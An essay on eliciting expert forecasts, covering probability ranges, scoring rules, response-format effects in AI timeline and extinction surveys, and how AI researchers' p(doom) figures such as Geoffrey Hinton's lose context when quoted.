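Cooke's better objection is that a range also requires exact numbers, since an expert who says "10% to 50%" has given two instead of one. If experts cannot tell whether their belief is 20% or 21%, it is hard to see how they can tell whether its lower end is 10% or 11%. The problem is less serious when experts are asked for conservative ends, as they usually are, because a range that starts slightly too low still covers what they believe.

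Kriegler's survey gives some idea of how much Cooke's objection explains. Its definitions were mostly careful. Greenland had to become "largely ice-free", and the deep-water flow in the Atlantic circulation had to fall by at least 80%. Wide ranges for events like these cannot come mainly from undefined terms. But other parts of the questions were looser. Each warming scenario covered a band of possible temperatures, so an expert with an exact probability for every temperature could still give a range for the band. Experts had to make their own assumptions about temperatures after 2200, which matter for an ice sheet that melts over centuries. The researchers also changed the definition of the El Niño event during the survey's final phase.

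Part of the ranges' width therefore came from the questions. An interviewer could find out how much by fixing one more detail at a time and asking again. When people in the dementia survey were told to suppose that they would or would not develop dementia, far fewer gave ranges for their other plans. If an expert's range for AI catastrophe shrank from 5–50% to 5–10% once the questioner defined "catastrophe", most of the original width would have come from uncertainty about what the word meant.

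### Asking for the range first

Many interviewers now ask for a range before a best estimate. In a widely used four-step method, an expert who has to estimate, say, the number of native plant species in a region answers these questions in order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

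Experts choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges to the same level before comparing them. One method scales the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose an expert says 200 to 500 species, with a best estimate of 300 and 60% confidence, and the analyst wants an 80% range. The ends are 100 and 200 species from the best estimate. Multiplying each distance by 80/60 gives about 133 and 267, so the new range is roughly 167 to 567. This is only a rule of thumb, since the expert might have given different numbers for 80%.

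*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a more elaborate version, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The expert writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine someone reporting a true value just outside those limits. If the expert would believe the report, the limits are too narrow and the expert should widen them. Next, the expert gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then divides each half of the range into two equally likely parts.

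The main reason for this order is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard or said. O'Hagan demonstrated it by asking about 180 people on his training courses for the probability that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. People who happened to get the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both figures. An expert who starts with a best estimate may likewise stay too close to it when choosing a range. If they start with a low and a high value instead, the effects of the two anchors should roughly cancel out.

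SHELF does not ask for 95% ranges, because people seem not to know what 95% confidence feels like. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. O'Hagan asked a small class how long they would allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the ride would not exceed, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups said about 90 minutes on average. It is easier to judge whether parts of a range are equally likely, because the expert only has to compare them with each other.

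Researchers have tested only parts of these procedures. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) found that experts were less overconfident with the four-step method than with a three-step version that left out the question about confidence. This supports letting experts state their own confidence, but it does not show that the range should come first. The researchers also did not compare either version with simply asking for a best estimate.

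In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether the order of the answers matters, using three online experiments with 550 adults from Canada and the United States. They randomly assigned people to give their best estimate either before or after the range and the confidence rating. The answers were all percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, or the share of survey participants who had petted a cat in the past three days. The ranges were therefore for quantities, though they look like ranges for probabilities because both can be written as percentages.

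The table compares the two orders. The error is the average distance between the best estimate and the truth. The last column uses ranges that the researchers rescaled to 80% confidence.

| Experiment | Error in points, estimate first / range first | Width of range in points, estimate first / range first | Ranges containing the truth, estimate first / range first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (179 people) | 22.1 / 20.5 | 42.0 / 42.7 | 62.4% / 67.6% |
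| 1b (217 people) | 21.6 / 19.7 | 43.6 / 41.4 | 67.5% / 67.1% |
| 2 (154 people) | 21.5 / 20.1 | 38.6 / 41.9 | 60.5% / 64.3% |

Whether people gave their best estimate before or after the range made no clear difference to how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the truth, and people were overconfident either way. This counts against the idea that people give narrower ranges because they anchor on an early best estimate.

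The effect on the best estimate was small. Each experiment used three types of question, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the nine comparisons. Mandel and colleagues concluded that people should be sceptical of the method. But the error was lower with the range first in all nine comparisons, and the pooled benefit was 0.285 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.45. Starting with a range probably helps a little. If an interviewer needs both a range and a best estimate, asking for the range first adds no work. If they want only the best estimate, the extra questions are hard to justify, because other methods produce larger improvements. In one earlier study, asking people four logically related questions and then correcting the inconsistencies in their answers improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations.

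Starting with a range may also keep people from contradicting themselves. In the dementia survey, people who gave a number first often contradicted it with their later range, while people who started with a range seldom did. The experiments may have missed this benefit because the researchers dropped 304 of 854 people for leaving too many questions unanswered or for giving contradictory answers, such as a best estimate outside their own range.

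None of Mandel's participants were experts, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. O'Hagan thinks it is impossible to say which of the leading procedures works best, because a proper test would require randomly assigning many real experts to different procedures and repeating this on many questions. He calls this a neglected area of research.

Some researchers have tried to fix narrow ranges afterwards. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests starting with an intuitive range and widening it by a fixed rule. The author guessed that the American football player Tom Brady had thrown for between 20,000 and 100,000 yards in his career, then widened this to between 13,000 and 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the original range. One example can't show that the rule works, and how much to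 widen would depend on the person and the subject. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) describe attempts to cure overconfident ranges as "only modestly successful".

### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

Forecasting tournaments prefer single numbers partly because a simple score can reward honesty. Suppose that a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening. If they say 30%, the Brier score they should expect is

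*0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21*

If they say 20% or 40% instead, the same calculation gives 0.22, which is worse. Any answer other than their real belief raises their expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Scoring a range by whichever end turns out closer to the truth would reward every forecaster for answering "0% to 100%". Suppose another forecaster's honest belief is 10% to 50%. Under this rule, they would get 0.25 if the event happens (the score for 50%) and 0.01 if it does not (the score for 10%). If they answered "0% to 100%" instead, they would get a perfect score of zero either way.

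The obvious repair is to charge for width. If the charge is 0.2 times the width, the forecaster with an exact belief of 30% should still expect 0.21 for an honest answer. If they pretend to be vague and say "14% to 67%", they should expect

*0.3 × (1 − 0.67)² + 0.7 × 0.14² + 0.2 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15*

The rule therefore rewards them for inventing a range. Raising the penalty to 0.5 stops this, but it also pushes forecasters who honestly have a range in mind to give a single number instead. A forecaster who says "10% to 50%" now scores 0.45 if the event happens and 0.21 if it does not. If they said "35%", they would score 0.42 or 0.12, which is lower, and so better, in both cases.

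No charge in between works either. If the charge is below 0.5, someone who believes exactly 50% does better by inventing a range. If it is 0.5 or more, then for any range, some single number does at least as well whatever happens.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that no rule that gives each forecast a single number as its score can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities, so a better formula would not solve the problem. *Scoring imprecise credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler) uses a slightly more general version of the theorem, which Seidenfeld's team published in 2012, to argue against philosophers who want to hold both that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth and that rational beliefs can be imprecise. These views are difficult to combine if no score can measure closeness to the truth in a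 way that favours honest ranges.

The theorem shows that a tournament organiser cannot treat ranges like single probabilities and expect the scores to make people report honestly. It does not show that imprecise beliefs are irrational or useless. In a survey with no scores or prizes, experts may have little reason to misreport a range, although a very wide one protects them from ever looking wrong.

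Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) note in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a forecaster with a vague belief often cannot tell which report would earn the better score, because the answer depends on which value in their range they use. They propose that the person who will act on the forecast settle this by announcing a rule for turning ranges into decisions, such as averaging the values or assuming the worst.

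Announcing one fixed rule does not ensure that forecasters report their ranges honestly. A forecaster who knows that only the midpoint matters has no reason to report the width honestly, because "10% to 50%" and "25% to 35%" are then interchangeable. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker reveal only the odds of using each rule, then pick one at random.

In a simple version, the decision-maker tosses a coin. On heads they act on the bottom of the range and give it a Brier score, and on tails they do the same with the top. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 10% and 50%, and who is willing to judge their prospects using 10% on heads and 50% on tails, does best by reporting exactly that range. The method is mathematically sound but demanding for a busy expert, who has to adopt someone else's attitude to uncertainty and change it depending on the coin toss.

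Ranges for quantities are much easier to score. Cooke recommends testing experts on questions from their own field whose answers the interviewer knows or will soon know. In one study of information security, 13 experts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true rates of various attacks. The best expert's ranges contained nine of the ten true values, about as many as they should have, while the worst expert's contained only one. Cooke's scoring method also rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well simply by giving enormous ones. In the long run, they get the best score by stating what they believe.

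Someone forecasting smaller AI disasters could use this approach by asking experts to give a range for how many people such disasters will kill next year, instead of a range of probabilities that one will happen. After a few years, anyone could compare those ranges with the actual death tolls to see whose to trust.

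## How the response format moves AI timeline and extinction forecasts

The October 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI included a large randomised test of response formats. For the timing of AI milestones, a random half of the respondents estimated the chance of an event by a given year (the fixed-years format). The rest estimated the year by which the chance would reach a given level (the fixed-probabilities format). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents who named a year gave much earlier forecasts than those who gave a probability.

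The test measures how much a forecast depends on which number the questioner asks for. Because both halves answered in numbers, it can't show how having to give a number changes the forecast of an expert who would rather use words or a range.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

The most ambitious milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the fixed-probabilities form, researchers gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%. On the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The format should make no difference to someone with a settled view. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years will write "20 years" next to 50% on the first form and "50%" next to 20 years on the second.

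Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve and averaged the curves within each group. The average reached a 50% chance in 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group. The groups were random halves of the same population, so the gap comes from the questions. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 in a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

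*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers for each format, and the gap appears there too, so the curves did not create it. The table includes a related milestone, the automation of all occupations.

| Milestone | Years until the chance is 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
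| All occupations | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For all tasks, the fixed-years group's forecasts took twice as long to reach a 10% chance and a 50% chance. Forecasts for a single job differed in the same way. Researchers asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

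The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is not a fluke of one survey. Its cause is less clear. Unsure people compressing their answers toward 50% can't explain it, because someone who believes 50% would still say 50%, and the date by which the probability reaches 50% would not move. Compression would also raise small probabilities, but the fixed-years group gave lower ones than the other group's dates imply.

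A more likely explanation is that each question format suggests a timescale. Someone who reads "within 40 years" may come to see four decades as a normal wait, while someone who has to name the year for a 10% chance starts with a date in the near future and works outward. If so, changing the listed years to 5, 10 and 20 should make the fixed-years forecasts earlier, which the next survey could easily test.

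The two formats also allow different extreme answers, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of years has no upper limit. When asked how many years it would take for all occupations to have an even chance of automation, people gave a mean answer of about 784,000 and a median of 70. A few must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

The trend between surveys is still valid as long as the comparison stays within one format. Among people who had to name a year, the shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 was far too large to be due to chance. Even the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

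### All tasks or all occupations

The survey's organisers also randomly chose some respondents to forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers from both formats, the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The gap was also over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

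Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. On this reasoning, the gap would be purely an effect of wording, much larger than the effect of asking for a year instead of a probability. But Grace and colleagues point out that the questions also differed in other ways.

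Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war or a ban on AI would reasonably give a later date without that assumption. But it would have to be a very common fear to explain the whole gap. In the original analysis, the combined forecast for all tasks reaches 80% around 2110. If a disruption prevented automation altogether, the chance of one would have to be about

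*1 − 50% / 80% = 37.5%*

to bring that 80% down to the 50% that respondents gave for occupations at about the same date.

Before giving their dates, the people who forecast occupations had also predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last replaced. Thinking about the hardest case probably made their dates later. That could be a bias, or a correction if the people who forecast "every task" were thinking only of easier tasks. Respondents may also think an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which of them to do.

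Answers to another question in the survey support the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the progress toward human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance. However, each answer covered only one area, and human-level performance in one area is easier to reach than superiority in every task.

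People usually report only one of the two dates, and Adamczewski found that it is far more often the task forecast than the occupation forecast. He suggests combining the forecasts and giving two probabilities, each with a year, instead of a median year. On that analysis, AI researchers put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

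### Different wordings of the extinction question

The extinction forecasts moved much less when the wording changed. Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances causing this, with no time limit. The second limited that to the next 100 years, and the third was about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing it. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively, according to AI Impacts.

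The median forecast was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. This looks like a mistake in reasoning, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. But the two sets of answers differed less than their medians did. For AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and for loss of control, 51% did. Because so many people answer in round numbers, that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

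All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. This is reassuring about the wording, but all four questions asked for percentages. If the percentage format inflates small risks, all four medians are too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

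### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed several hundred college graduates from the general public alongside its 2022 tournament. They first answered in percentages, giving a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the AI risk at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the specialists that it couldn't have learned from random people online.

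The researchers then gave the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for human extinction had fallen from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000.

The units and the examples changed at the same time, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeated question and its list of very small probabilities as a hint that their first answer was too high.

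In follow-up work, the institute removed the least likely events from the list of examples and found that several respondents were picking the lowest number on it. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In either case, their answer depends on where the list ends, so the same person would say 1 in 300,000 if the rarest event listed were death by lightning.

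The units may also affect forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that people mostly see percentages for things like elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and odds for things like lotteries. A 0.1% risk of extinction sounds low, while the same risk written as 1 in 1,000 sounds high.

Another commenter proposed a way to separate the two causes. One group would answer in percentages after seeing percentages for rare events, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing odds for only fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die. If the first group gave tiny numbers and the second did not, the examples would be the cause.

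### Would experts shift as much?

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. People who have discussed the result disagree about how far it would apply to them.

Intelligent people outside the field can use percentages loosely. Karger described an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Knowing how AI works may not protect experts from the same habit. The response format could also affect experts far less than the public and still change the conclusion. A 5% forecast that fell by a factor of only 1,000 would become 1 in 20,000.

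But an employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the response format affected the tournament's experts less because most already had views on the subject, and that superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. Grace and colleagues also suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may reduce the effect.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that its respondents did not say 5% when they meant something far smaller:

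- Someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more. It would be odd if the true beliefs included many such high figures but hardly any around 5%.
- Researchers had seen the effect only once, and nobody had shown that the odds format gives more reliable answers.
- People who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines should have come across other rare events and lowered their figures. They gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

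The first argument counts against rounding as an explanation for the 5% answers, but not against the possibility that people use 5% to mean "small but worth worrying about". The college graduates' median was also 5%, and given their answers in odds, most of them can't have been rounding.

The argument from the high answers supports the mean better than the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.4%. If everyone who said 5% or less really meant 0.01%, the median would fall to 0.01%, but the mean would fall only to 10%. In the actual survey, just over half of respondents to the general extinction question gave less than 10%, so the median comes from this lower group.

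A single striking result needs to be replicated, and the odds format may be the less accurate one. People who pick the lowest number on a list are not giving a careful estimate. The higher figures from people who have thought more about AI are some evidence against a large effect of format. But worried people also tend to spend more time on the subject, and they may have spent that time discussing the risk in percentages.

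Experts with settled views would probably shift much less than the public did, but most of the survey's respondents did not have settled views. Only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Many of the others could be quite sensitive to format, and a tenfold shift would not be surprising.

The bias can also run in the other direction. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute, describes research showing that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. It proposes asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. An expert who refuses to give a percentage might well answer such a question.

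### When a share of votes became a probability

Even a well-informed panel's forecast can mislead readers who don't know what the panel was asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In an early wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

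A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out in November 2025 that nobody had asked the panelists for those chances. The panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

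An average answer of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs. One panelist may be certain that the votes will split 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. They think that the rapid scenario has no chance of getting the most votes. Another may expect the panel to be unanimous, with a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid". If they report the average share they expect, they also answer 23%. With three options, a scenario can come first with just over a third of the votes, so a panelist could even think that "rapid" had a chance of almost 69% of winning narrowly, and otherwise expect it to get no votes at all:

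*69% × 1/3 = 23%*

One of the institute's researchers defended the question in the comments, arguing that nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid". The institute can, however, count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them best. But panelists then have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress, and people can misjudge what others think. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants in the 2022 tournament who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range risk forecasts.

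By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the description of the result in its report and announcement, without changing the experts' answers. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The forum post also criticised the scenarios, and the correction could not fix that problem. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario described little or no progress. The critic feared that this would anchor panelists, leading them to treat substantial progress as the minimum.

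The researcher replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. This answers the complaint that sceptics had no option, but an anchor can influence even people who have a suitable option. Rapid progress since then has made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for software, but that doesn't show whether the descriptions affected the panel's answers in 2025. To find out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a near-stagnation scenario.

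### The panel's timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's current forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert forecast was 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

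Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this if it happened. Unlike the question about scenarios, this does ask for the probability of an event. But the two answers belong together. Someone who gives a 70% chance before 2100, and thinks that AGI is equally likely to come before or after 2050 if it comes at all, puts the chance by 2050 at only

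*0.7 × 50% = 35%*

Other forecasts from 2026 put AGI much earlier. In February, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In October, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because each uses a different definition of AGI. The panel's date also depends on when most panelists will accept that AGI exists, which could be years after a company first claims to have built it.

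Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. The panelists also assigned probabilities to ten levels of impact AI might have by 2040. Level 7 is comparable to the impact of credit cards, level 8 to that of electricity and level 9 to that of agriculture. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The format was the same both times, so the rise probably reflects a change of opinion.

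### Which format is more accurate?

If two formats give different dates, at least one of them misrepresents what people expect, but it is harder to show which. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a similar choice of format, with 1,147 people recruited online. Participants forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a particular day. In the quantile format, which resembles fixed-probabilities questions, they gave the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, which resembles fixed-years questions, they divided 100% among five ranges of values.

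Everyone answered several sets of questions in a randomly assigned order. People who did well in the quantile format tended to do well again later. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. Accuracy in surveys two to four explained 66% of the differences in people's other quantile scores, compared with 17% for probability scores.

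Part of the reason is that luck affects the scores. In simulations, when an outcome was very surprising, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on unlikely values could get a perfect score in the probability format, so a good forecaster would look worse than they were.

This makes quantiles better for identifying skilled forecasters, but it doesn't show that they produce better forecasts. The researchers scored the two formats with different measures of accuracy, so the scores aren't comparable. Quantiles also confused some participants, who gave values that fell as the probability rose, such as a 25% chance of the outcome being below 90 and a 50% chance of it being below 80. AI researchers would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the automation of all human work is far less familiar than exchange rates a few weeks ahead.

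Researchers can test response formats for small probabilities on events whose frequency they know. Karger's example was the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. In 2024 he described early results from a few hundred people in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though he wasn't yet sure the finding would hold up. Such tests can help rule out poor formats, but a format that does well on them may still fail for extinction, for which nobody has statistics.

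Events have begun to provide evidence about timeline forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that domain experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a similar conclusion after scoring 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. AI models reached 94% by September.

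Fixed-probabilities questions produce earlier dates, which these results favour, but any method that made forecasts earlier would have done better in this period, including subtracting ten years from every answer. Todd compared groups of people and did not test whether the same people were more accurate in one format than another.

If machines could outperform humans at every task by the end of 2030, about seven years after the 2023 survey, that would be only weak evidence that the fixed-probabilities form gives more accurate forecasts than the fixed-years form. Linear interpolation between the survey's median raw answers gives this outcome a chance of about 15% on the fixed-probabilities form and 7% on the fixed-years form, so it would favour the fixed-probabilities form by about two to one. A single toss landing heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being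 fair.

Comparing the formats on more milestones would help less than one might expect. Grace and colleagues collected forecasts in both formats for 39 tasks, but a general acceleration in AI would bring most of those tasks forward together, and the format with earlier dates would then be more accurate on nearly all of them.

A better test would check which format put the milestones in the right order, regardless of how early its dates were. The survey's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but the jump in FrontierMath scores already casts doubt on that order. If one format's forecasts had placed mathematics earlier in the order, that would be evidence for that format.

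## What is lost when AI experts are pressed for one risk figure

Readers can look up the exact question behind the 5% from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, but they can seldom do that for a p(doom) from a podcast or a social media post. For example, a host asks a well-known researcher for a number, the researcher says 20%, and someone adds it to a list beside answers from people who had different catastrophes and time frames in mind.

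### The details behind a number

In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, includes both estimates. A list with one number per person would have to omit one of them.

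Both estimates also assume that someone builds powerful AI. A reader who accepts the 46% but sees only an even chance of anyone building it would put the overall risk from this source at 23%.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft list from 2023, includes a third Christiano figure, 10%, for how much worse he expected the future to be because people fail to align AI with human goals. This is an expected loss, not the probability of an event. Someone could arrive at 10% by expecting a one-in-ten chance of losing all of the future's value, or by being sure of losing a tenth of it.

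Deadlines go missing too, as the campaign group PauseAI warns in its own *List of p(doom) values*. When Hubinger said "over 10%", he meant within the next decade. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within seventy years would be

*1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%*

If much of the danger comes after the next ten years, someone who gives 10% for the rest of the century is far less worried than Hubinger, although both would appear on a list as 10%. If nearly all the danger falls within those ten years, the two roughly agree.

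An expert's estimate can depend even more on what people do about the risk. In 2019 Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% if nobody worked on safety, 30–40% with a typical effort and 10–20% with the best one. AI Impacts lists all three figures, but a compiler who copied only one could make Gleave look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which they chose.

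Experts' estimates also change. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years. According to AI Impacts, many of the people on its list had said their probability varied from day to day or was very rough.

Some experts' ranges are so wide that a single number would misrepresent them. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered a question about human extinction with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023, an interviewer gave his own guess as more than 10% and less than 90%, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike replied that he would probably give that range too. Leike had just heard that range, so his answer may reveal little about where he would have put the ends himself.

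### Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at first declined to give a number. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed and said it was between naught and 100 percent. He then said it was "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say." *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a post transcribing the exchange, criticizes news articles for often repeating those two words without the full context.

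Later that year he said about 10%. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he explained how he chose his public figure. He thought the risk was above 50%, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

Hinton's own view lay outside the range, so the range did not show how unsure he was. He had adjusted his view toward other people's, which can be sensible when they have seen the same evidence. But a reader may take 10% to 20% as a Nobel laureate's independent judgement, when it is closer to his impression of what his acquaintances think.

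In December 2024 a BBC radio presenter asked Hinton whether his view had changed, and he answered "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported this as the chance of human extinction within thirty years, up from his earlier 10%. In April 2025 he told CBS there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", which need not mean that anyone dies. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* also quotes him calling this estimate a "wild guess". He thought nearly all experts could agree that the probability was very likely between 1% and 99%. On another occasion, described in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years and said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

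He was blunter on CNN in August 2026, saying "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Herb Scribner quoted part of this the next month in an Axios news story, *Enough predictions* (2026). Ana Maria Constantin covered a later interview in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). The table compares these two articles with two other Axios pieces and two lists.

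| Where the figure appeared | Figure | Event | Deadline | Mentions that Hinton called it a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all* | 10–20% | "Doom", which can mean several things | None | Yes |
| Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* | 10–20% | Human extinction | None | No |
| Scribner | 10–20% | Societal collapse | None | Yes |
| Constantin | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | No, but reports that he was not predicting anything specific |
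| If Anyone Builds It | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None | No |
| PauseAI | "Kinda 50-50", earlier 10% | Good outcomes for humanity | None | No |

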